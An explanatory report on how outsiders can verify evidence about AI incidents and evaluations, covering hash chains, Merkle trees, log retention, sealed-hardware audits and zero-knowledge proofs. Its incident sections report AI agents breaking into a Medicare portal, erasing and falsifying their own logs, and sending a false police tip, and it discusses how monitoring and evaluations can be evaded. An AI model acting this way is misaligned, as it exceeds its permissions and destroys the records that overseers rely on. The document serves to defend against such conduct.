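# Verifiable evidence about AI incidents and capabilities, and its effect on governance

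## What makes evidence about AI checkable by outsiders

Governments, companies and researchers make decisions about artificial intelligence using evidence that few of them can examine. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold most of it. They run the tests, keep the records and largely decide what others learn. People working on verifiable evidence look for ways to let outsiders check what developers report, so that decisions depend less on trusting the developers.

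Some of the evidence concerns incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds. The rest concerns capabilities and comes mostly from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Both kinds of evidence depend on logs, the records that software writes as events happen. The log of one run by an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps with little supervision) is called a transcript. It contains the agent's messages, its actions and any reasoning it wrote down.

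### Who holds the evidence, and why their word is not enough

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers know and outsiders mostly do not: the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. Outsiders cannot easily get this information by repeating the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so testing a public product may not reveal what a developer's most capable system can do.

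Before the current laws existed, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers report dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) to governments, independent experts and one another. Developers would receive rivals' reports only if they contributed their own, and only governments would receive details of how a company trains its models.

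Each of these recipients has a reason to want more than an assurance. A regulator may have to defend a decision against a company that disputes the facts. A rival that delays a product because of someone else's warning falls behind if the warning was wrong or was meant to slow competitors. Researchers need to know how a result was produced before they can build on it.

History gives some reason for caution about relying on companies' own accounts of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes how tobacco manufacturers in 1954 paid for public statements stressing uncertainty about tobacco's harm while their own privately funded research confirmed it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The report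 does not suggest that AI companies share these motives, but outsiders would need checkable evidence even from companies that don't, because a sincere developer may still not know what its own systems did.

### From event to decision: the Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the government agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives this chronology, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

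An event leaves evidence only if something records it, and records can be incomplete or disappear. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that Asymmetric Security, a forensics firm investigating OpenAI agents' activity on 55 websites, had found signs that the agents erased records. Outsiders usually have even fewer records to work from. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, used the public records of a web-scanning service. They saw three hacking attempts and no sign that any had succeeded, but could not rule out success through private scans or some other route.

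Somebody then has to find the event in the records and interpret it. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No staff can read that many transcripts, so what reviewers find depends on what they search for. Analysts outside the company must also work out whose agent left the traces. Cable and colleagues linked two of their three cases to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged, because the targets, tactics and timing matched. They graded their confidence, and called their traces from November 2025 weaker evidence.

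The tabled documents place the attempt on the health institute before the breach of 19 June, whereas the scanning records show attempts on the same institute on 20–21 June. These may well be separate episodes, but the public traces alone are not enough to establish whether they are.

An incident report can be slow to reach the people who can check it. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI wrote that its review had "found no evidence" of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials, and offered supporting evidence. The agency's own staff began checking on 14 September and confirmed the next day that the vulnerability existed. They could test for it on the agency's server, but the agent's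 instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's transcripts.

Good evidence can still reach decision-makers too late. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach about three months after it happened and nine days after the email. A taskforce and a rapid review followed, and the case strengthened the government's push for AI safety legislation in 2027. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and conceded that it should have responded better.

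### Four properties of good evidence

The failures along this chain differ in kind, and four terms keep them apart.

- **Authenticity**: the record comes from the source and system that its holder names.
- **Integrity**: nobody has changed the record since its creation.
- **Completeness**: nobody has left out anything relevant.
- **Validity**: the evidence supports the conclusion that people draw from it.

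Evidence can be genuine, unaltered and complete and still not support the claim it is used for. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests whether its model understands laboratory safety by giving it 200 multiple-choice questions, and the model gets 180 right. The developer hands over the test software's full, unedited record of the questions and answers. An outsider then notices that the correct option is also the longest one in 180 of the questions. A program that knew no chemistry and always picked the longest option would get the same score, so the result does not show that the model understands laboratory safety. Bengio and colleagues note that multiple-choice formats often let models reach correct answers by shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

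OpenAI's "found no evidence" statement supports the conclusion that the agent did not access patient records, but only if the logs would have recorded such access and the reviewers had all the logs.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Two standard tools of cryptography deal with integrity and authenticity. Both are cheap and already in use all over the internet.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, computed by a public algorithm called a hash function. The function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to recover a file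 from its hash if the file's contents can't be guessed.

Suppose a developer finishes an evaluation on Monday and gives a regulator the hash of the results, keeping the results themselves private. A year later a dispute arises and the developer hands over the file. The regulator computes the hash again. If it matches Monday's, the file has not changed since Monday. The regulator did not have to hold any secrets in the meantime. (If the file is short or predictable, somebody could guess its contents and test each guess against the hash, so a careful developer adds a long random string before hashing.)

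A hash cannot reveal edits made before the file was hashed. If a developer runs five evaluations and hashes only the most flattering one, the hash proves nothing about the other four. A hash also does not identify who made it.

A digital signature lets a recipient confirm who sent a file. The signer creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software combines the private key with the hash of the file to produce the signature. Anyone can then run a check with the public key, which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. This identifies the signer only if the recipient knows whose public key it is and the signer has kept control of the private key. A signature on a notice like OpenAI's would let an agency confirm the sender within seconds, but it would not show whether the agent had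 looked at patient files, because people can sign false or mistaken statements.

### How much a check is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a rough idea of what checking buys. Take a regulator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. A report of the danger arrives. Reports of this kind appear 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not. The revised probability is the share of all such reports that are true:

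(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The report has tripled the regulator's estimate, but the model is still probably safe. Safe models so outnumber dangerous ones that even a modest false-report rate produces more false reports than true ones. If checks cut that rate from 20% to 2% and nothing else changed, the same report would raise the estimate to about 82%.

| Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous | 20% false-report rate | 2% false-report rate |
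|---|---|---|
| True reports | 80 | 80 |
| False reports | 180 | 18 |
| Chance of danger after a report | 31% | 82% |
| Chance of danger when no report appears | 2.7% | 2.2% |

Reporting every real danger would help much less, raising the estimate only to about 36% if the false-report rate stayed at 20%.

The bottom row shows that removing false alarms barely changes what a regulator can infer from the absence of a report. That inference depends on whether true reports get out. If a developer withheld half of the true reports in the right-hand column, the chance of danger when there is no report would nearly triple, to 6.4%. Complete reporting therefore matters most when the evidence looks reassuring.

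The figures are illustrative, and real regulators have no track record from which to estimate such rates. Cryptography alone also cannot reduce the false-report rate to 2%. Signatures and hashes remove forged and altered reports, but not authentic reports that are false because the test was badly designed.

### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

Regulators have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they act. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Measures based on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues adds that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions.

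If acting would prevent the harm completely, it is worthwhile on average whenever the probability of the danger times the size of the harm exceeds the cost of acting. At a probability of 31%, the harm must be more than about three times the cost, and at 82%, more than about 1.2 times. The better evidence can therefore change the regulator's decision about smaller harms. For a catastrophe, either probability may be enough to justify acting, and a regulator who insists on 82% will sometimes wait too long.

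Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to treating the supply of evidence as fixed. They argue that too high a bar for evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and set out 15 regulatory goals to that end. This seems right, since a duty to disclose or keep records is far less burdensome than a ban if the danger proves imaginary. But it does not settle what a government should do while the evidence is still coming in.

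The California Report reached a similar position in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should draw on developers' knowledge and risk assessments, because developers know the most about their own models. But they also see a need for verification, concluding that transparency alone is insufficient because tobacco companies managed to distort public understanding even after independent evidence had appeared. They recommend company disclosure together with third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harms after release.

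California adopted part of this in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. Analysts disagree about how much verification the law provides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation is more critical, objecting in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

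The two accounts disagree less than they appear to. The Carnegie study describes the law as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. So far the state has gone further with disclosure than with verification, and proposals for independent audits are largely attempts to close that gap.

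## Keeping logs that cannot be changed unnoticed

A hash can reveal changes to a finished file, but an AI agent keeps adding records throughout its run. An investigator reading them weeks later needs to know that nobody has edited, removed or reordered them. Cryptographers solved most of this problem decades ago. With AI agents, it is harder to decide what to log, who should keep the log and how long to keep it.

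### What the log should contain

An ordinary server log records when a request arrived and from which address, which is rarely enough to explain what an agent did. *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a guide for engineers from the company Darinor, lists three questions that routine logging leaves unanswered: what the model saw, why it picked a particular tool, and whose authority it acted under. Answering them requires a log with roughly the following entries.

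| Entry | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which system acted, and whether a later test uses the same one |
| Instructions, and everything else the model read | Whether a person, a file or a web page prompted the action |
| Tool calls, with inputs and results | Which servers the agent contacted, what it sent and what came back |
| Written reasoning | How the agent described its purpose, which may differ from what drove it |
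| Timestamps | The order of events, and how they match other parties' records |
| Permissions in force | Whether the agent went beyond what its operator allowed |
| Identity of the agent and of whoever started it | Which of many agents acted, and who answers for it |

Operators should keep the web pages and files that an agent read, as well as their own instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. (The three are the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, and "super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current official term for AI.) If hidden text on a web page told the agent to break into a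 server, the agencies count the action as instructed, and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Without a copy of the page, nobody can later tell whether the break-in was instructed.

Since a developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, each run should have its own identifier as well as the model's name. The identifier should preferably be tied to a signing key so that no other program can write under it. According to the National Law Review, guidance on AI agents from the US and allied governments lists identity spoofing and agent impersonation among the risks. Identifying agents is even harder for outsiders, as Cable and colleagues found with their scanning records. The think tank GovAI addresses this problem in its proposals on agent attribution.

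The fullest log usually comes from the harness, the software that feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls. A business that builds an agent on another company's model normally runs the harness itself, and the model's provider may hold a temporary copy of the prompts and outputs. When a frontier developer runs its own agents internally, it controls the model, the harness and the storage, so the only records outside its control are those of the servers the agent contacted.

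### Building a hash chain

A hash chain ties every record to all the records before it. Let r_i be the i-th record, H the hash function, and || the joining of two strings end to end. The chain starts from a fixed public value h_0, and each new record produces a new hash:

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || r_i)

Each hash therefore depends on its own record and all the records before it. The example below has three records, with four-character hashes invented for readability. After the log is finished, somebody changes "outside server" in record 2 to "internal server".

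| Record | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 02:14, agent starts task | a41c | a41c |
| 2. 02:31, agent requests file from outside server | 7d09 | 19f3 |
| 3. 02:40, agent ends task | e58b | c260 |

If the editor doesn't change the stored hashes, an investigator who recomputes the chain gets 19f3 at record 2, where the log has 7d09. If the editor also replaces 7d09 with 19f3, the mismatch moves to record 3, because h_3 was computed from the old h_2. Deleting record 2 also causes a mismatch at record 3, because h_3 was computed from h_2 rather than h_1.

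*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling which tools agents may use, includes a working hash chain. Each row holds a sequence number, its own hash and the previous row's hash. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break and whether it is a missing number, a wrong link or a change to a row's contents.

### Why somebody else must hold the latest hash

A company that controls the whole log could change a record and recompute every later hash, producing a consistent chain that ends in c260. Only someone who already has the original hash, e58b, could detect the change. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that its design can detect a complete rewrite by a privileged user only by comparison with a hash stored elsewhere.

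Companies can deal with this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, a practice called anchoring. The recipient could be a regulator or a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. It could also be a public register that only accepts additions, or a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that these options may give similar protection but require trust in different parties. If the company runs the register itself, outsiders still have to trust the company.

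The recipient gets 32 bytes that reveal nothing useful about the log's contents, so trade secrets are a poor reason to refuse to send them. If a developer had anchored its transcripts on the night of an event like the Medicare breach, the agency, which was notified 83 days later, could have confirmed that the transcript it was shown had not changed since June.

Anchoring covers only records that already exist. If a company anchors its logs daily, outsiders have to trust the company about records made since the last anchor, which can be up to a day's worth. An anchor also shows only that a record was written by a certain date, so a company that anchors its logs a month after an incident has proved very little about that month.

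### Merkle trees: proving one record among a million

Hash chains make it awkward to check only part of a log. To prove that record 400,000 belongs to a chain of a million, the company would have to hand over the 600,000 later records too, so that the investigator could recompute the chain to its end. The company could keep the records' contents private by chaining their hashes instead, but the proof would still take about 19 megabytes.

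A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes the proof far smaller. It hashes each record separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. With four records:

a = H(r_1), b = H(r_2), c = H(r_3), d = H(r_4)

e = H(a || b), f = H(c || d)

top hash = H(e || f)

The company gives the top hash to an outside party, as it would the last hash of a chain. To prove later that r_3 was in the set, it supplies r_3, d and e. The investigator computes c from r_3, then f from c and d, then the top hash from e and f, and compares the result with the hash the outside party holds. If r_3 has changed by even one character, the two will differ.

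With four records, each proof needed two supporting hashes. Doubling the number of records adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to each proof. With 2^20 (1,048,576) records, a proof therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

| Records in the log | Hashes in a proof | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
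| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

Certificate Transparency, a public system built on Merkle trees, records the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. It now protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same approach to agents' actions. Such systems also produce consistency proofs, which show that today's tree contains yesterday's records unchanged, with new ones added only at the end. Outsiders can then compare the top hashes they have received to find out whether the operator is showing different logs to different people.

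Speed does not look like much of an obstacle for agents either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with Merkle trees over batches of records and anchors the results on a blockchain. Its design goal is to add less than a millisecond per event, and the anchoring runs in the background so the agent does not have to wait.

### Disclosing some records and withholding others

Small proofs make partial disclosure practical. Say that an investigator needs the 500 records that concern one server, and that the rest of a million-record log is full of customers' data. The company can hand over the 500 records with 320 kilobytes of proofs and keep everything else. (It should add a random string to each record before hashing, as with any short file.)

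Each proof also reveals a record's position, because the investigator has to know whether to join each hash on the left or the right. If the company discloses records 401 and 403, the investigator can see that record 402 exists and ask for it.

A company can still disclose only the records that suit it, so it is better for the investigator to pick the positions after the company has lodged the top hash. If 1% of the records show a violation, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But if the violation is a single record in a million, the probability falls to 0.03%. Random checks are therefore useful for finding widespread problems, but an investigator looking for one break-in needs to search the whole log or have somebody trustworthy do it.

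### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

A broken chain shows that a record is missing but can't restore it. Write-once storage guards against such loss by accepting new records and refusing to overwrite or delete old ones until a set date. It costs more, and not every record needs it. In its Logging Reference Architecture, released in August 2026 for federal civilian agencies, CISA asks agencies to decide which data must be immediately searchable, which need only be retrievable and which must be immutable. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA also wants agencies to protect the logging system as "a security-critical capability", since an intruder who controls it can corrupt evidence.

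An AI agent may tamper with the logs of its own actions. Asymmetric Security's investigators found signs that OpenAI's agents had erased records, and the Hugging Face case, covered in a later section, involved falsified ones. The recorder should therefore run on a separate machine, with credentials that the agent does not have. In *aiAuthZ*, the agent must ask a separate service for permission to use a tool. That service writes the log entry, and the agent's machine holds neither the keys nor the rules.

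Keeping the log outside the system it records seems to matter more than the cryptography. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent's harness. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small and the errors were planted, but the result is unsurprising because a hash function processes a false entry the same way as a true one.

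Darinor advises building the log in the harness because no other component sees both the full text given to the model and every tool call. A second recorder outside the harness can still catch the harness's errors. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, which would be a natural place for this second recorder. The gateway can record that the agent contacted a server, but not why. A request that appears in the gateway's log but not in the harness's needs explaining.

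### How long to keep it

Evidence often expires before anyone looks for it. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach internally 54 days after it happened. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it in late September (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). OpenAI keeps its copy of business customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Darinor. In both cases, a log deleted after 30 days would have been gone before the company documented or detected the incident.

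Some customers arrange for the provider to store nothing, which is called zero data retention. They may have good reasons, such as privacy law, but a US Justice Department memo of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors to assess whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, writes that the memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice whose reasonableness prosecutors should assess in light of the risks. The memo also tells them to ask whether the company kept other evidence, and whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems.

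The Department of Justice (2026) intends the guidance for companies that develop or use AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the guidance creates no new legal duties and that the department does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI. Still, prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide how to treat the company, so being unable to reconstruct events may leave it worse off.

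The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs. Six months would have covered the delays in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, but would have left little time for an investigation afterwards. Companies can suspend deletion once they suspect an incident, and GovAI has made proposals for preserving such data.

A system can keep its logs for longer without keeping personal data forever. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of each record and erases them after the retention period, but never deletes the row. The hashes cover a digest of the contents and the decision taken, so an investigator can still verify the chain after the contents are erased. They can prove that the system allowed a certain tool call in March, but can no longer read what the agent saw beforehand, which often explains its behaviour.

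### The first hours, and the chain of custody

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) proposes that a developer spend the first six hours preserving evidence before interpreting it. The response team would secure the logs, record the versions of the models and evaluations involved, restrict access, and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. It would also record what it observed separately from what it thinks happened. Xiyue describes this as an early-stage proposal, but preserving evidence first makes sense because the developer has the fastest access to the evidence and the strongest incentives to settle on a convenient explanation.

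These hours can begin only when somebody notices the incident, so the team depends heavily on what the system saved automatically in the weeks before. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines that are created for one task and then deleted. This advice is otherwise sound, but it makes records harder to keep, because any record not copied off such a machine is lost with it. The team should also keep a copy of the exact model, since it may need to repeat the run and a retrained model may behave differently.

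From then on, investigators need a chain of custody, which is a list of everyone who has held the evidence, when they had it and what they did with it. Hashes make the list easy to check. For example, an analyst copies a transcript from the archive, computes its hash and writes down the hash and the time. An outside firm receives the copy, computes the hash again and signs for it. Everyone works on copies, and the original stays in the archive. If two hashes differ, the list shows who held the file before and after it changed.

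AI-written summaries need particular care. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October 2026 that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during testing, because of the volume of data (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In its logging guidance, CISA treats AI output as derived data, not as an authoritative record. It asks agencies to preserve the link to the original so that others can reproduce or challenge the result, which an investigator who receives only the summary cannot do.

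### What the EU and US agencies ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and monitor the system after its release. Providers and the organisations using the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

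The Act's logging articles do not require hash chains or outside anchoring. They also largely do not cover the setting in which many of the 2026 incidents occurred, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The fifth is "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence". Hoefer writes that the agencies call for tamper-resistant logs, reconstruction of what the agents did, an analysis of root causes and an after-action report. Another practice is to validate and secure the monitoring systems. The agencies also want developers to work with independent external auditors.

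They also cover near misses, and an incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The NSA's own announcement (2026) is less precise, describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer that followed only the announcement might not preserve the logs of an agent that disabled its monitoring and did nothing else.

All ten practices are voluntary, so a frontier developer that keeps poor records of its internal agents would go against the US guidance without violating any requirement in it. The EU's logging duties would mostly not apply.

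### What an unchanged log leaves open

If a clock is wrong, or the software records that a tool call failed when it succeeded, a hash chain will preserve the error. It will also preserve any gaps in the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a non-goal because it can protect the events that reach the recorder but cannot guarantee that all of them do. Hardware attestation, which the next section explains, can help establish which program wrote a log, but even a genuine program may miss an event.

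*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives a short proof that stronger cryptography would not reveal an action missing from the log. The proof compares a world where the agent never took a forbidden action with one where it did but the action was never logged. The company's signed entries and the hashes it lodged with an outside party are identical in both worlds, so every check succeeds in both and the checks cannot show which world is real.

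Proving a violation is easier than proving that none occurred. One authentic record of the action and a complete list of what the agent had permission to do can be enough to prove a violation. Proving that none occurred requires independent records that would have shown one. In the Medicare case, Services Australia's own servers would have to supply those records, covering every route to the patient files for the whole period.

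## Proving that an evaluation was run as claimed

An intact log can establish what one agent did on one occasion. Claims about what a model is capable of usually rest on evaluation scores, and developers mostly measure those themselves. As South, Camuto and colleagues observed in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), outsiders have to take such results at face value, because repeating the tests is costly or impossible. If a developer announces that its model scored 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, a reader has to trust the developer about the following:

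- **The model**: whether the named model took the test, and not a weaker version of it.
- **The test**: whether the model answered all the questions, in their original form.
- **The settings**: which instructions and tools the model had, and how long it could reason.
- **The runs**: whether the developer ran the test once, or several times and picked a result.
- **The deployed model**: whether customers or staff use the same model that took the test.

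A developer can noticeably change a reported score, without altering any record, by choosing which run to report. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. Its scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points between runs. If the developer runs the test ten times and reports only the highest score, that score will be about 55% on average. If the test measures something dangerous, the developer may prefer to report the lowest score, which would be about 45%.

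### Running the test inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change what happens inside. The hardware also holds a private key that never leaves the chip, and uses it to sign attestations, which are statements identifying the program and data the enclave used.

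Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to solve a problem between developers and auditors. The developer doesn't want to reveal the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the questions, since the developer could then train the model on them. Their protocol works like this:

1. The enclave starts from a public program and creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation containing a hash of the program and the new public key.
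2. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation. The developer then encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the questions and the code that runs the test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave computes hashes of the model and the test. It runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated compartment that stops the auditor's code or the model from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
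4. The test code produces one overall score. The hardware signs a second attestation, which ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave publishes it in a public log and shuts down.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the checks in step 2. The signature must trace back to the chip maker's certificate, and the program's hash must match a version that the checker trusts. The attestation must also include a random number that the checker has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. Someone who reads the score a year later would check the signature and the program's hash, then compare the hashes of the model and test with the ones they expected.

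The second signature has to cover the score as well as the hashes, or somebody could attach a different score to a genuine attestation. (The paper's text includes the score in the signed statement, but its pseudocode lists only the hashes.)

The protocol deals well with the choice of test and settings, because both are part of the code and data that the enclave hashes. It also makes picking a favourable run harder. The developer can't rehearse on questions it has never seen, and the enclave publishes its first attestation before it receives the model. Outsiders could therefore look for enclaves that started but never published a score, although they would not know which model, if any, the developer had loaded.

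### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the design with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. These enclaves run on ordinary processors and have limited memory, so the team compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The speeds below are measured in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

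| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model on an ordinary processor | Uncompressed model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave ran about 110 times slower than the graphics chip and cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper reports a cost overhead of 21.7 times, but this figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the slowdown came from not using a graphics chip, since the enclave was only 10% slower than a similar processor without an enclave. The loss of accuracy also seems to come mainly from compression and a shorter prompt limit, because the compressed model did no better outside the enclave.

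Some newer graphics chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, can run enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that using them could cut the overhead to about five times, but they warned in 2025 that the technology did not yet support enclaves spanning several chips, which the largest models need.

Companies have begun to offer the approach commercially. Tinfoil (2026), which sells enclave software, describes a "verifiable clean room" that runs an auditor's test on a developer's model weights and releases only the results. The company worked on this with a researcher from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels.

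### Trust in the chip maker and the building

An attestation is only as reliable as the key that signed it. A chip maker that misused its keys, or a thief who stole them, could make a false attestation look genuine. In the prototype, Amazon supplied both the enclave technology and the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This would make the score harder to fake, but it would also increase the risk of theft, because a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the weights and the questions.

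Physical attacks are harder to defend against. Researchers have attacked enclaves by making a memory module misreport its size, which lets an attacker reach protected memory through a second address. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's guarantees for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This may be acceptable to a cloud customer, since the cloud company has little reason to tamper with its own machines. In an audit, however, the developer may own the data centre, and it has the most to gain from a false score. High-stakes audits should therefore run in a data centre that the developer does not control.

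Attestation also shows which program ran, but not whether it works properly. If the test code marks wrong answers as correct, the enclave will sign the inflated score.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove a statement such as "the model with this fingerprint, given this prompt, produces this output" without revealing the weights. The proof relies on mathematics rather than trust in hardware. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a recent proof system whose main steps are typical, although it is not zero-knowledge.

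1. The developer converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. Models normally use rounded decimals, and their output can depend on the order in which a chip adds them up. A proof needs a computation with exactly one correct answer.
2. The developer commits to the weights. It expands them into a longer list with built-in redundancy, puts the list into a Merkle tree and publishes the top hash. If the list is twice as long as the original, changing a single weight changes at least half of its entries, so a few random checks would almost certainly expose a switch.
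3. The developer runs the model on the prompt and commits in the same way to every intermediate value.
4. Software expresses the computation as a long list of equations, for example that one value is the product of two others. The developer produces a proof that all of them hold.
5. The checker verifies the proof against the published hash, the prompt and the output. This takes far less work than running the model, and the checker never needs the weights.

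Step 4 depends on a way of checking many equations at once. Let e_1, e_2, ..., e_n be the errors in the n equations, so that an equation that holds has an error of zero. The errors are combined using a random number t:

E(t) = e_1 + e_2 t + e_3 t² + ... + e_n t^(n−1)

If every equation holds, E(t) is zero for any t. If any equation fails, E is a non-zero polynomial, which equals zero for at most n − 1 values of t. For example, errors of 0, 2 and −1 give E(t) = 2t − t², which is zero only when t is 0 or 2. Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as hours do at 12. If the prime were 101, checking E at a random t would miss these errors 2 times out of 101.

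Real systems choose t from a much larger set. Solberg's system draws t from about 2^124 values, so with a million equations the chance of missing an error at this step would be less than 1 in 10^31. Software derives t from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to, so the developer can't choose a convenient value. The sumcheck technique lets the checker confirm the total from a few values instead of all n errors.

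Those few values can still reveal something about the weights. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by mixing in random numbers. Sable does not, and Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

### From minutes per answer to FlashProve

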